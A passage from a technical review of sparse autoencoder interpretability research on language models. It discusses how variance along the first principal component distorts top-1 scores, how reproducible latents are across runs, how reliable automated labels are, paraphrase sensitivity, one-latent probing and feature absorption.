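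The problem is worse for a top-1 score. In Qwen, a latent that lies exactly along PC1 and always has the best coefficient would explain 99.89% of the variance, all of it along PC1. A reconstruction that captured everything outside PC1 but missed 1% of the variance along it would score lower, at 99.0%.

A score guarantees something about the variance outside PC1 only if it exceeds $w_1$. Even if the reconstruction is perfect along PC1, a total score of $S$ requires it to explain at least

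$$\frac{S - w_1}{1 - w_1}$$

of the rest. In Gemma-2-9B, where $w_1$ is 69%, a top-1 score of 80% would mean that the latents explained at least 35% of the variance outside PC1. In GPT-2, where $w_1$ is 97%, the same score would be compatible with explaining none of it.

Tiles can also make a truncated score misleadingly low. In the example with two latents, keeping one at its encoder value leaves a squared error of 6² + 8² = 100 out of 144, so the explained variance is 31%. If the latents' directions were $0.3v \pm 0.95u$, each would need a value of 20, and keeping only one would give about −178%. Since the largest activations carry most of the variance, poor results on them could make the score for the whole dataset low or negative, even if the strongest latents describe ordinary tokens well. A top-1 score is therefore much easier to interpret if researchers also report it for the variance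 outside PC1.

How much this matters for published SAEs depends on preprocessing. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs normalise each activation first. The unexplained share of variance outside PC1 is 1.03 times the overall unexplained share in the normalised space, but 10.9 times in the original space. For Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs from Google, the median ratio is about 2.1.

### Remedies and where they help

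Delisle and Tan tested several ways to make the top latents more reproducible, including adding a penalty on the sum of the latent values to the TopK loss. In the earlier example, one latent along PC1 needs a value of 12, while the two tiles need a total of 20, so the penalty favours latents along PC1. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%. Reconstruction and the number of active latents barely changed.

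The penalty did not replace the tiles with a single latent. The number of latents moderately aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300 per run, but 72% of them now recurred, so the runs agreed much better on how to divide PC1 among several latents. The strength of the penalty also needs care, because the same setting left almost no latents active in a separate set of GPT-2 runs with a different training setup.

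Delisle and Tan's main remedy is the one described earlier, removing PC1 before training. The table shows how often latents recurred with and without this step:

| Model | Variance along PC1 | All latents, standard SAE | Top 50, standard SAE | Top 50, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
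| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

An existing SAE can benefit without retraining. After leaving out every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01, 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred. This excluded no more than 4% of the latents in use. For GPT-2, keeping all the latents but ignoring the first token of each text when ranking them was nearly as effective, and raised the share that recurred from 5.5% to 70%. Ignoring the first token is less promising for Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 still accounts for 99.7% of the variance without that token.

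The top latents of the two Gemma models already recurred, so removing PC1 could not help much. The same was true of the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance and 96% of the top 50 latents recurred without correction. In the image model DINOv2, removing PC1 barely improved reconstruction, and the share of all latents that recurred fell from 29% to 17%.

Removing PC1 also does not solve the wider problem that Paulo and Belrose described. Across the language models, 44–68% of all latents recurred, whether or not PC1 was removed. These SAEs were trained on only five million distinct activations, each used about 16 times, so larger training sets might give different figures.

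### Evidence that SAEs find stable latents

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They pair the latents of two runs one to one and average the pairs' cosine similarities, ignoring sign. The average was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs trained on language model activations.

The 0.80 figure is an average similarity, not a share of latents, so it conflicts less with the lower figures than it appears to. An average of 0.80 guarantees only that a third of the latents reach 0.7. If matched latents had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.4, an average of 0.80 would mean that about 73% recurred.

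Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. Suppose that two TopK SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly, and that no two different sets of *k* latent values produce the same reconstruction. With enough varied data, their dictionaries must then be identical apart from order and scale. For *n* latents, the theorem uses $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples to guarantee this, which is already 940,800 for 16 latents and *k* = 3, though in an experiment of that size, 50,000 examples were enough for TopK SAEs to recover the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97. SAEs never reconstruct real activations perfectly, so the theorem does not cover language models, and Song and colleagues treat their result there as empirical evidence.

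Their artificial data also show that a latent that fails to recur is not necessarily wrong. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true directions, its best matches to the true directions had an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other. Both runs found the true directions but used their spare latents differently.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask whether latents recur when the dictionary size and training data change, a harder test than changing the seed. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic directions, and prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more of these directions, starting with the most common. Many latents in a small SAE should then reappear in every larger one.

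They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in each of the five larger sizes. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of directions matched. Principal components matched at most 15% of the time, with a median of 1%, so similarity between the collections alone does not seem to explain the result.

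This is good evidence that common latents are not arbitrary, but we can infer little from it about the rest of a large dictionary. Even if all 4,096 latents of the small SAE had matches, they would account for only 3% of the largest SAE's latents. The results may also not hold for token-by-token activations inside language models, which Peng, Kleinberg and Garg name as a natural next step.

Their theory could explain why some latents disappear as dictionaries grow. In one example, a small SAE had a latent for words starting with "a". Medium-sized SAEs split it into latents for "ab", "ap" and so on, each of which mixed the general direction with a specific one. The largest SAE had separate latents for the general property and the specific ones. The medium-sized SAEs no longer split the latent when they could use more active latents, so a small *k* may produce mixtures even when the underlying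 directions are stable.

### Whether a token's strongest latent recurs

A direct test would check whether the strongest latent on each token matches the strongest latent on the same token in another training run. Existing results suggest that whether they match depends on the token.

Tokens with very large activations make up only 1–3% of the text but account for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan found that about 63 of the 64 latents active on these tokens were at least slightly aligned with PC1 in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The strongest latent on such a token is almost certainly one of these, and it is unlikely to recur in another run unless it is one of the few that lie almost along PC1. On ordinary tokens, only about three active latents were aligned with PC1 in GPT-2 and one in Pythia-1.4B, but 27 were in Qwen.

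On ordinary tokens, however, the strongest latent is probably one that recurs in nearly every run, although another run that contains it might rank a different latent first. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Given the number of latents in each group, about 38 of the 64 latents active on a typical token are stable and only about three are unstable. Stable latents are also more likely to have very large values when active.

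If training a second SAE would take too much compute, statistics from a single run can help identify the latents that are likely to recur. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* combines six such statistics into a classifier that gives a stable latent a higher score than an unstable one about 87% of the time. A score based only on how often a latent is active does so 61% of the time.

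## Tests of labels: whether descriptions fit the strongest latents

A latent that recurs in every training run can still have the wrong label. Labels usually come from automated interpretation, in which one language model describes a latent and another tests whether the description predicts when the latent is active. The result depends heavily on which inputs researchers use for each step.

### How automated interpretation works

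Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, use a typical version of the procedure to find labels for sorting documents by topic:

1. They run every document through the SAE and record each latent's value.
2. For each latent, they collect ten documents with the highest values, ten with middling values and ten on which the latent is inactive.
3. A language model reads these documents and describes, in 4 to 10 words, what the active ones share and the inactive ones lack.
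4. A second language model receives only the description and one document at a time, and predicts whether the latent is active. It judges 30 documents on which the latent is active and 30 on which it is not.
5. They score the predictions with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and accept labels that score at least 0.8.

That threshold is less demanding than it sounds. A model that always answered "active" would be correct on half the documents and miss none of the active ones, for an F1 of 0.67.

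Many versions of the procedure show the labelling model only the strongest examples. Suppose a latent has values of 8 to 10 on texts about court rulings and 1 to 3 on other formal prose, which is 50 times as common. The top 20 examples are all about court rulings, so the label will be "court rulings", which is wrong for 98% of the texts on which the latent is active. Reading only the strongest latent doesn't avoid this problem, because a latent can rank first at a value that is low for that latent. The one in this example can rank first at a value of 3 if the others are weaker.

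A label can also be wrong in two ways that need separate tests. The latent's precision is the share of inputs activating it that contain the labelled concept, and its recall is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate it. Precision matters when someone infers that a text is French because its strongest latent is labelled "French", while recall matters when they infer that a text is not French because that latent is inactive.

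Random test inputs can make a rare latent look well labelled. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that is active on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither. The label "Socrates" then gets a perfect score, despite leaving out Los Angeles, because it correctly predicts that the latent is inactive on every input.

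Using equal numbers of active and inactive inputs fixes this but hides the latent's poor recall. Suppose a latent is active on one text in 1,000, and its concept appears in 90% of the active texts and 5% of the inactive ones. On a balanced test, the label scores an F1 of 0.92. But in 100,000 ordinary texts, the concept appears in 90 active texts and 4,995 inactive ones, so the latent is inactive on 98% of the texts that fit its label.

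Zhang and Wang use a ranking test instead. A language model writes a label from the 20 text sequences with the highest values. It then receives the label and three other sequences, with high, medium and low values, and must rank them without seeing the values. The score is the share of questions in which it ranks all three correctly, so random guessing gives 17%.

The ranking test is better at catching labels that are wrong about how strongly a latent activates. For 80 artificial latents, the researchers compared the correct label with one that swapped the high and medium cases. The ranking test scored the correct label higher for all 80. A test that predicts values in fixed steps did so for 67, and tests that ask only whether the latent is active did so for at most 22.

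### Labels of the most dominant latents

Zhang and Wang developed the test to find out whether labels are as good for the latents that matter most on an input as for the rest. They measure a latent's importance by its share of the total activation, which they call dominance:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|}$$

The top-1 latent has the highest dominance on its input by definition, but it does not necessarily explain the most variance. In the earlier example with latent values of 3, 2.5 and 2.5, the largest latent has a dominance of 37.5% and explains 28.6% of the variance alone, while each of the others has a dominance of 31% and explains 51.6%. In the example where two latents partly cancel, the larger has a dominance of 56% and explains only 5.9%. Dominance ignores the directions of the latents, and the shares add up to 100% however badly the SAE reconstructs the activation.

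The study covers more than 600 SAEs of seven types and over 28,000 latents. The SAEs come from SAEBench, two other public collections and 162 new training runs. The largest language model in the main benchmark is Gemma 2 2B. For each SAE, Zhang and Wang averaged each latent's dominance over all tokens, divided the latents into four equal groups, and tested up to 20 from each group.

Labels of the most dominant quarter ranked all three sequences correctly 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the other three quarters. The most dominant quarter did worse in 65.2% of the SAEs. Overall the effect is small, with Cohen's *d* (the difference in standard deviations) of −0.28, but it varies a lot between types of SAE:

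| SAE type | Most dominant quarter | Difference from the rest, in points | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 | −1.11 |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 | −0.78 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 | −0.59 |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | −3.2 | −0.44 |
| ReLU | 60.5% | −1.1 | −0.22 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 | not significant |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 | not significant |

Zhang and Wang suspect that the JumpReLU and Gated SAEs showed no deficit because their default settings left many latents active. On artificial data, where the researchers controlled sparsity directly, JumpReLU had the largest deficit.

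The average deficit persisted when labels could be longer, when the comparison included only latents that were active about equally often, and when a much stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote or judged the labels. It also appeared in some SAEs for larger models, including Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

It is less clear how far this applies to the top-1 latent, because the most dominant quarter probably contains the strongest latent on most tokens but also many latents that seldom rank first. The comparison also leaves out the rare, specific latents that make up much of a large dictionary. A latent qualified only if it was active in at least 80 sequences, which is 5% of the 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens in the typical setup, so even the "least dominant" quarter consists of fairly common latents.

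Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. In ReLU SAEs, 26% of the ten most dominant latents had a redundant partner within the top quarter.

Some of these pairs share a direction but are active in different contexts, which the paper calls feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, latent 41902 is active on "the" and latent 46571 on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but in the test text the first was active 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together seven times. Adding either direction to the network's activations changed the next-token scores in almost the same way. Labels based on the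 texts where each latent is active would describe two different contexts and would not show that both latents contribute nearly the same thing to the activation. About 21.5% of redundant pairs were active at largely separate positions.

### Frequently active latents can have a role without a usable label

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* gives a more favourable account of latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Such latents overlap with the dominant ones, since being active often raises average dominance. The paper finds roles for many of them in Gemma 2 2B:

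- **Position.** Some latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- **First letters.** Latent 15287 in layer 25 is active on 16% of tokens. Of the 100 possible next tokens it affects most, 98 begin with R.
- **Confidence.** Some latents have little direct effect on which token comes next but influence how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options. Removing one pair of them made the predictions more certain.
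- **Current topic.** Some latents seem to stand for whatever a passage is about, so their meaning changes from text to text.

The last group is the hardest to label. Latents 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 have nearly opposite directions. In one text, the first was active on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer. In another, they were active on healthcare and a press conference.

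To test this, the researchers pushed the model's activations towards one latent of such a pair and had the model continue the text. A language model then judged whether the continuation was more like the passages where the first latent is active or those where the second is. For the 11 pairs that worked best, the judge could not decide in 2–5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, compared with 53–80% when they came from other texts. The researchers could not rule out that the directions also have a general meaning that is hard to describe.

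These findings are compatible with the lower scores that Zhang and Wang interpret as evidence that dominant latents mix several concepts. But their main test limits labels to 15 words and sequences to 16 tokens, so a latent that tracks the current topic or the position in a long paragraph would do badly even if it has a single function. Either way, the label is a poor guide to what the strongest latent represents on a given token. A latent that mixes concepts calls for a better SAE, while one that tracks position may only need a better description. Showing the labelling model which next tokens the latent promotes would probably be enough to identify the letter R.

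### Whether the latent stays active when the meaning stays the same

Even a label that fits every text that activates a latent may also fit many texts that don't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for this without using labels. They show a language model 15 short texts that activate a latent, ask it to write ten similar ones, and measure the share of new texts that activate the latent. In early trials, adding an automated label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. The labels sometimes seemed too general to the researchers.

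In a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million latents, most of the latents tested scored well. But of the 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Label scores and sensitivity correlated at only 0.24.

Bad writing doesn't seem to explain the failures. Human annotators compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a latent with its real examples, without knowing whether each text had activated it. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the latent.

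The scores probably overstate how reliably latents activate on text that fits their labels. Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often stopped activating when the example was shortened, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. The new texts are also modeled on the latent's own examples, mostly those that activate it most strongly, and a label such as "harmful requests" covers much more than variations on 15 harmful requests.

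Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging 92–94% in those with 65,000 latents and 85–87% in those with a million. Among SAEs of the same size, it rose slightly with the number of active latents.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, find the opposite effect of the sparsity budget. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, averaged the activations over each text, and checked which latents stayed active when the text was paraphrased. Across three dictionary sizes, "rare" latents, which are active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, stayed active 64.5% of the time with *k* = 32, 59.1% with *k* = 64 and 49.7% with *k* = 128. Reconstruction improved as *k* increased. Dictionary size, which ranged from 3,072 to 12,288 latents, made almost no difference.

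The cause is competition near the TopK cutoff, where the latents' values are closer together when *k* is larger. In one SAE with *k* = 128, the weakest latent kept and the strongest one dropped differed by less than 0.01 on 54% of inputs, compared with 10% in an SAE with *k* = 32. A slight change in wording can then swap them. In one case, paraphrasing a sentence moved a latent from 128th to 155th.

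The two studies probably disagree about the budget because they count different cases. Tian and colleagues start mostly from texts on which the latent is strongly active, and a larger budget makes it easier for such a latent to be kept. Huang and colleagues count every text on which a latent is active, and a larger budget adds many latents that are barely strong enough to be included. The studies also use different types of SAE, and only one separates out rare latents.

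Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of paraphrases, and those furthest above it in only 0.6%. The top-1 latent is at least as far above the cutoff as any other latent on the same input, so it should nearly always stay active. A paraphrase could still swap the two strongest latents, which would change the top-1 label, but both sensitivity scores would count both latents as having stayed active.

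Huang and colleagues also tried to make latents more stable by adding a term to the training loss. The term penalises the SAE when latents active on a text do not score clearly higher on its paraphrase than the latents that just miss the cutoff there. On new texts, the share of rare latents that stayed active in GPT-2 rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The method did not help in Gemma 2 9B, where fewer latents scored close to the cutoff.

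### Adding an adjective

If latents stand for independent properties, a paraphrase should leave the active latents unchanged, and added information should only add to them. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) test this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by comparing sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". The word "shovel" should keep its latents in the second sentence and perhaps gain one for yellow.

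Adding adjectives before a noun typically removed 20–60% of the latents originally active on the noun, and the losses grew with more adjectives. The researchers built 200 series of phrases with up to five adjectives each, and looked only at the latents active on the noun. The patterns were broadly similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. TopK SAEs can't pass this test even in principle, because any new latent has to displace an old one, but other types of SAE have no such limit.

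Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to earlier layers of Gemma 3 270M and found that, in the middle of the network, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier. On the noun, about 80% of these had scores close to zero before the sparsity rule was applied, so they had faded below the threshold rather than been strongly suppressed by the new context.

Absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one, does not seem to explain most of the loss, because Matryoshka SAEs behaved similarly even though they are designed to reduce absorption. Some of the loss may be legitimate, since the adjective also changes the word before the noun from "a" to "yellow", and a latent for "noun straight after an article" should then switch off.

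The study counts latents as on or off, regardless of how strongly they activate. If most of the lost latents are the weakest ones, as the paraphrase results suggest, the top-1 latent may be fairly safe. But the lost latents had only slightly lower label scores than those that stayed, so a good label gives little assurance that a latent will stay active after a harmless change to the sentence.

### Latents for reasoning, or for phrases that go with it

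Broad labels such as "reasoning" are also risky because a latent may respond only to the recognisable wording that usually accompanies the concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that sparsity pushes SAEs towards capturing this wording.

They model an activation as the sum of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a part that varies with the content of the reasoning. Suppose the cue has length 1 along a single direction, and the varying part also has length of about 1 but is spread evenly over 100 other directions, so its typical size along each is 0.1. If the directions are perpendicular, a ReLU-style penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the cue keeps a value of 0.7. If the 100 other coefficients follow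 a normal distribution, each has only a 0.3% chance of staying nonzero. The strongest latent is therefore the one for "wait", although the reasoning makes up half of the squared length.

To see whether this happens in practice, Ma and colleagues compared latents on reasoning texts and ordinary web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents that differed most between the two, a common way to look for reasoning latents. They then added to the ordinary text a few of the words or short phrases that most activated each latent.

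Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became more active. This range includes effects as weak as a Cohen's *d* of 0.2, and the researchers used the largest effect among several ways of inserting the words, which makes a weak effect easier to find. In the 14 combinations in the main results, 23 to 66 of the 100 candidates still showed a large effect, with *d* of at least 0.8.

The candidates that did not react to inserted words went through a second test. A language model guessed what each latent detects and tried to write two kinds of counterexample. One was non-reasoning text that activated the latent to more than half its maximum. The other was a paraphrase of real reasoning that kept the argument but left the latent below 5% of its maximum. The model had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three of each.

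It judged none of the 248 latents tested to be a genuine reasoning latent, with high confidence for 236 of them. Many detected openings such as "Let's break down" or the formal tone of "We are given".

The test's search, with ten rounds of feedback, might find exceptions even to labels that most people would accept. Running it on latents with simple, well-established labels would show how much a failure means. The result also applies only to single latents chosen by this comparison, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a group of latents could still represent reasoning together.

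This finding helps to interpret the sentence categories of Venhoff and colleagues, who used the largest latent to choose the next kind of reasoning step. Phrases such as "Let's break down" are good clues to the next step, so a latent that detects only the phrase could work well. That would not show that a label such as "breaking down the problem" describes what the latent detects.

### Labels in untrained networks

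Even an accurate label may not describe anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues scored automated labels for SAE latents from trained and randomized Pythia models. In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the randomized models as for the trained ones.

Many latents in the randomized models simply track a particular word, so their labels may be correct. But these latents can raise an average label score as much as latents for more abstract concepts, so a label score for top-1 latents needs the same comparison with a randomized network as explained variance does.

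### Small budgets give more dependable labels

The most favourable evidence for reading a few strong latents comes from Joh and Yu's work on topics. They trained TopK SAEs on whole-document vectors from three collections of newsgroup posts, scientific abstracts and news stories, and labelled latents at *k* = 4, 8, 16 and 32. In all three collections, the share of latents in use whose labels passed the test, averaged over dictionary sizes, was highest at *k* = 4 and fell with each increase in *k*.

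The counts for the newsgroup posts, with a dictionary of 2,048 latents, show how quickly the best labels can disappear:

| Budget *k* | Labels with F1 of at least 0.80 | Labels with F1 of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 453 | 73 |
| 8 | 721 | 53 |
| 16 | 577 | 7 |
| 32 | 282 | 1 |

More labels pass the lower threshold at *k* = 8 than at *k* = 4, because a very small budget leaves many latents unused. In larger dictionaries, bigger budgets often produce more good labels in total. With 20,480 latents, the number that pass the lower threshold rises from 307 at *k* = 4 to 1,923 at *k* = 32. But these make up a smaller share of the latents in use than at *k* = 4, so an active latent picked at random is less likely to have a dependable label.

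Latents with poor labels can still carry useful information. With 2,048 latents, raising *k* from 8 to 32 increased the F1 for recovering the newsgroups' real topics from 0.56 to 0.66, even though far fewer labels passed. Keeping only the well-labelled latents generally made the topics worse. Joh and Yu therefore use one SAE with a large *k* to identify a document's topics and another with a small *k* to describe them.

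Joh and Yu's advantage for small budgets does not contradict the finding that dominant latents have worse labels, because Joh and Yu compare SAEs with different budgets, while Zhang and Wang compare latents within the same SAE. However, the small-budget advantage may not carry over to single tokens, and the smallest budget with tested labels is four, not one.

The advantage may also come partly from the test itself. With *k* = 4, a latent counts as active only if it is among the four strongest on a document, so the active examples tend to be clear cases. With *k* = 32, they include many documents that activate the latent only weakly, and labels are more likely to fail on these. If so, a label in an SAE with a large *k* might be accurate when its latent ranks first and unreliable when it ranks thirtieth. Researchers could check this by scoring each label only on inputs where its latent is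 the strongest.

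## Tests against known answers: labelled and synthetic data

Tests of a latent's label depend on a language model to write that label. Researchers can avoid this by starting from a known answer, using either texts that people have already sorted by some property or artificial activations built from directions the researchers chose. Labelled texts show whether a latent separates a known concept from everything else. Artificial data can also show whether the latent has the right direction, which nobody can check directly in a real language model.

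### Probing with one latent

Probing means training a simple classifier on a network's activations to predict a property of the text. One-latent probing allows the classifier to use only a single SAE latent:

1. Run labelled training texts through the network and the SAE.
2. Choose the latent whose average value differs most between texts with the property and texts without it.
3. Fit a classifier to that latent's value and score it on texts that were not used for training.

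The chosen latent may not be the strongest on any text, so a good score does not show that someone reading only the top-1 latent would see it.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or a sentence is grammatical. They probed Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each text. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

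On almost all datasets, the AUC rose steadily as the SAE probe used more latents, so the best single latent usually misses information that other latents carry. The main comparisons therefore use 16 or 128 latents. To test whether SAE probes add anything, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data for each dataset, with and without SAE probes among the options. With them included, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also did not help when training data were scarce or unbalanced, and they did worse than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

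This is evidence against using SAEs as classifiers, but only weak evidence that their latents are meaningless. Logistic regression can combine every number in the activation to suit the task, while an SAE learns its latents without seeing the task. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the network's true concepts might offer only a mild advantage.

### Accurate latents with wrong labels

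They also looked for the best single latent for each dataset among 128 candidates and had GPT-4o label it. Some of the labels have little to do with what the latent detects:

| What the dataset asks | AUC of the best latent | What the latent's label describes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain "living room"? | 0.999 | Rooms in a house, particularly living rooms |
| Is it in Italy? | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
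| Is it in the United Kingdom? | 0.978 | Professional roles, locations and organisations |
| Is the headline clickbait? | 0.967 | Events, activities or items in particular settings |
| Is the historical figure male? | 0.892 | References to women |

The Italy latent ranks an Italian example above a non-Italian one 98.9% of the time, but someone who trusted its label would conclude that a text about Italy was about academics. One possible explanation is that the latent's strongest examples were lists of authors with Italian surnames, and the labelling model based its label on the lists rather than the surnames. Elsewhere in the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the clickbait latent as being about places, attractions and travel, so two language models described the same latent differently and neither mentioned clickbait.

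The latent for male historical figures has a reasonable label and works in reverse. When the latent is inactive, the figure is more likely to be a man, so someone who reads only active latents could not use it to recognise men.

A high AUC can also be misleading. One latent scored between 0.988 and 0.991 on three datasets for identifying different news categories, and 1.000 on a dataset for identifying short texts. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it tracks text length, which presumably differed between the positive and negative examples in the news datasets. Another latent distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop.

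The "living room" latent is labelled accurately, but it responds to a narrower range of text than the label suggests. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64. The latent was not active on the French phrase, and it was more active on the English phrase than on its translation into any of 15 languages.

One latent, which seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, exposed errors in a standard grammar dataset. It disagreed with the dataset on sentences such as "He will can go", which the dataset listed as grammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of the dataset's labels. On these disputed sentences, the latent agreed with the language models more often than logistic regression or a 128-latent probe did. All three classifiers had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must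 have done worse on the other sentences. A classifier with only one latent has little capacity to learn either a dataset's mistakes or what it gets right.

### Scores with one, two and five latents

SAEBench's own probing test uses 35 tasks from five datasets, covering professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. It averages each latent over the whole text and reports accuracy instead of AUC. Its developers later added a version based on the 113 datasets. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran both on four published SAEs, five times each:

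| SAE | Five datasets: 1, 2 and 5 latents | 113 datasets: 1, 2 and 5 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 latents | 75.6%, 80.4%, 87.1% | 76.3%, 78.2%, 80.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 latents | 72.2%, 77.3%, 85.2% | 76.3%, 78.0%, 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 latents | 78.2%, 82.5%, 86.9% | 74.2%, 75.8%, 78.5% |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 70.0%, 77.6%, 82.2% | 69.0%, 70.4%, 72.4% |

Using five latents instead of one adds 9 to 13 percentage points on the five datasets but only 3 to 4 on the 113, so how much one latent misses depends heavily on the choice of concepts. That choice also affects how the two Gemma SAEs compare. With one latent, the smaller SAE leads by 3.4 points on the five datasets, but the two are tied on the 113.

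Karvonen and colleagues compared seven types of SAE by training more than 200 of them on the same data. The probing scores fell within a narrow range. Matryoshka SAEs did best with 40 to 200 active latents, but the highest one-latent scores overall came from ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and more than 200 active, even though ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction. All types clearly beat a probe that uses a single entry of the activation vector, which scored 65%. Their advantage over principal components was much larger with five latents than with one.

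One-latent probing also distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones, which explained variance and label scores often do not. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with its trained weights and with its initial random weights. Probing single latents of the random network's SAEs worked about as badly as probing single entries of the activation vector, or worse. Part of the difference comes from the network itself, since a probe on the whole activation reached 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the random one.

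### Absorption

A latent with a high average score can still fail on particular words. One cause is absorption, in which a more specific latent is active instead of the general one.

Suppose the perpendicular unit vectors $s$ and $w$ stand for "starts with S" and the word "snake", and the activation on "snake" is $s + w$. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both to be active, each with a value of 1. But a latent with direction $0.71s + 0.71w$ can reconstruct the activation alone, with a value of 1.41. This uses one latent instead of two and lowers a ReLU SAE's sparsity penalty from $2\lambda$ to $1.41\lambda$, so training favours it. The "starts with S" latent is then active on "sand" and "silver" but not on "snake".

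The strongest latent on "snake" is then the snake latent, and the label "snake" correctly predicts every input on which it is active. But the first letter accounts for half of the squared length of the latent's direction, and the label omits it. Someone checking for the first letter would find the "starts with S" latent inactive and might wrongly conclude that the network does not represent that letter for this word.

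Absorption also raises the top-1 reconstruction score, so a dictionary that separates concepts less well can score higher. On "snake", separate latents for $s$ and $w$ each account for half of the activation's squared length, whereas with absorption the top-1 latent accounts for all of it.

Spelling is convenient for testing this because the first letter of every token is known. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on the activations for each letter, which gives a direction for that letter, and use one-latent probing to find the letter's main latent. For each test token that the classifier gets right, they compare how much the main latent and the other latents contribute along the letter's direction:

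$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{contribution of other latents}}{\text{contribution of other latents} + \text{contribution of main latents}}$$

In the example, the snake latent contributes 1.41 × 0.71 = 1 along $s$ and the main latent contributes nothing, so absorption is 100%. If the main latent contributed 0.3 and the snake latent 0.7, absorption would be 70%. Partial absorption is common, and several latents often share the snake latent's role. With the default settings, the measure counts any other latent that contributes even slightly in the letter's direction, so some of the score may come from accidental overlap.

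In feature splitting, narrower latents jointly cover a general property. For example, one latent may cover capital S and another lower-case s. The top-1 latent is then more specific than expected, but its label can be complete. In absorption, the general latent still seems to cover the property but has exceptions that its label doesn't predict. Karvonen and colleagues distinguish the two by adding latents to the letter probe one at a time. If a latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they treat it as part of a split and count it among the main latents. A latent for lower-case s would probably pass this test, while one for "snake" covers too few tokens.

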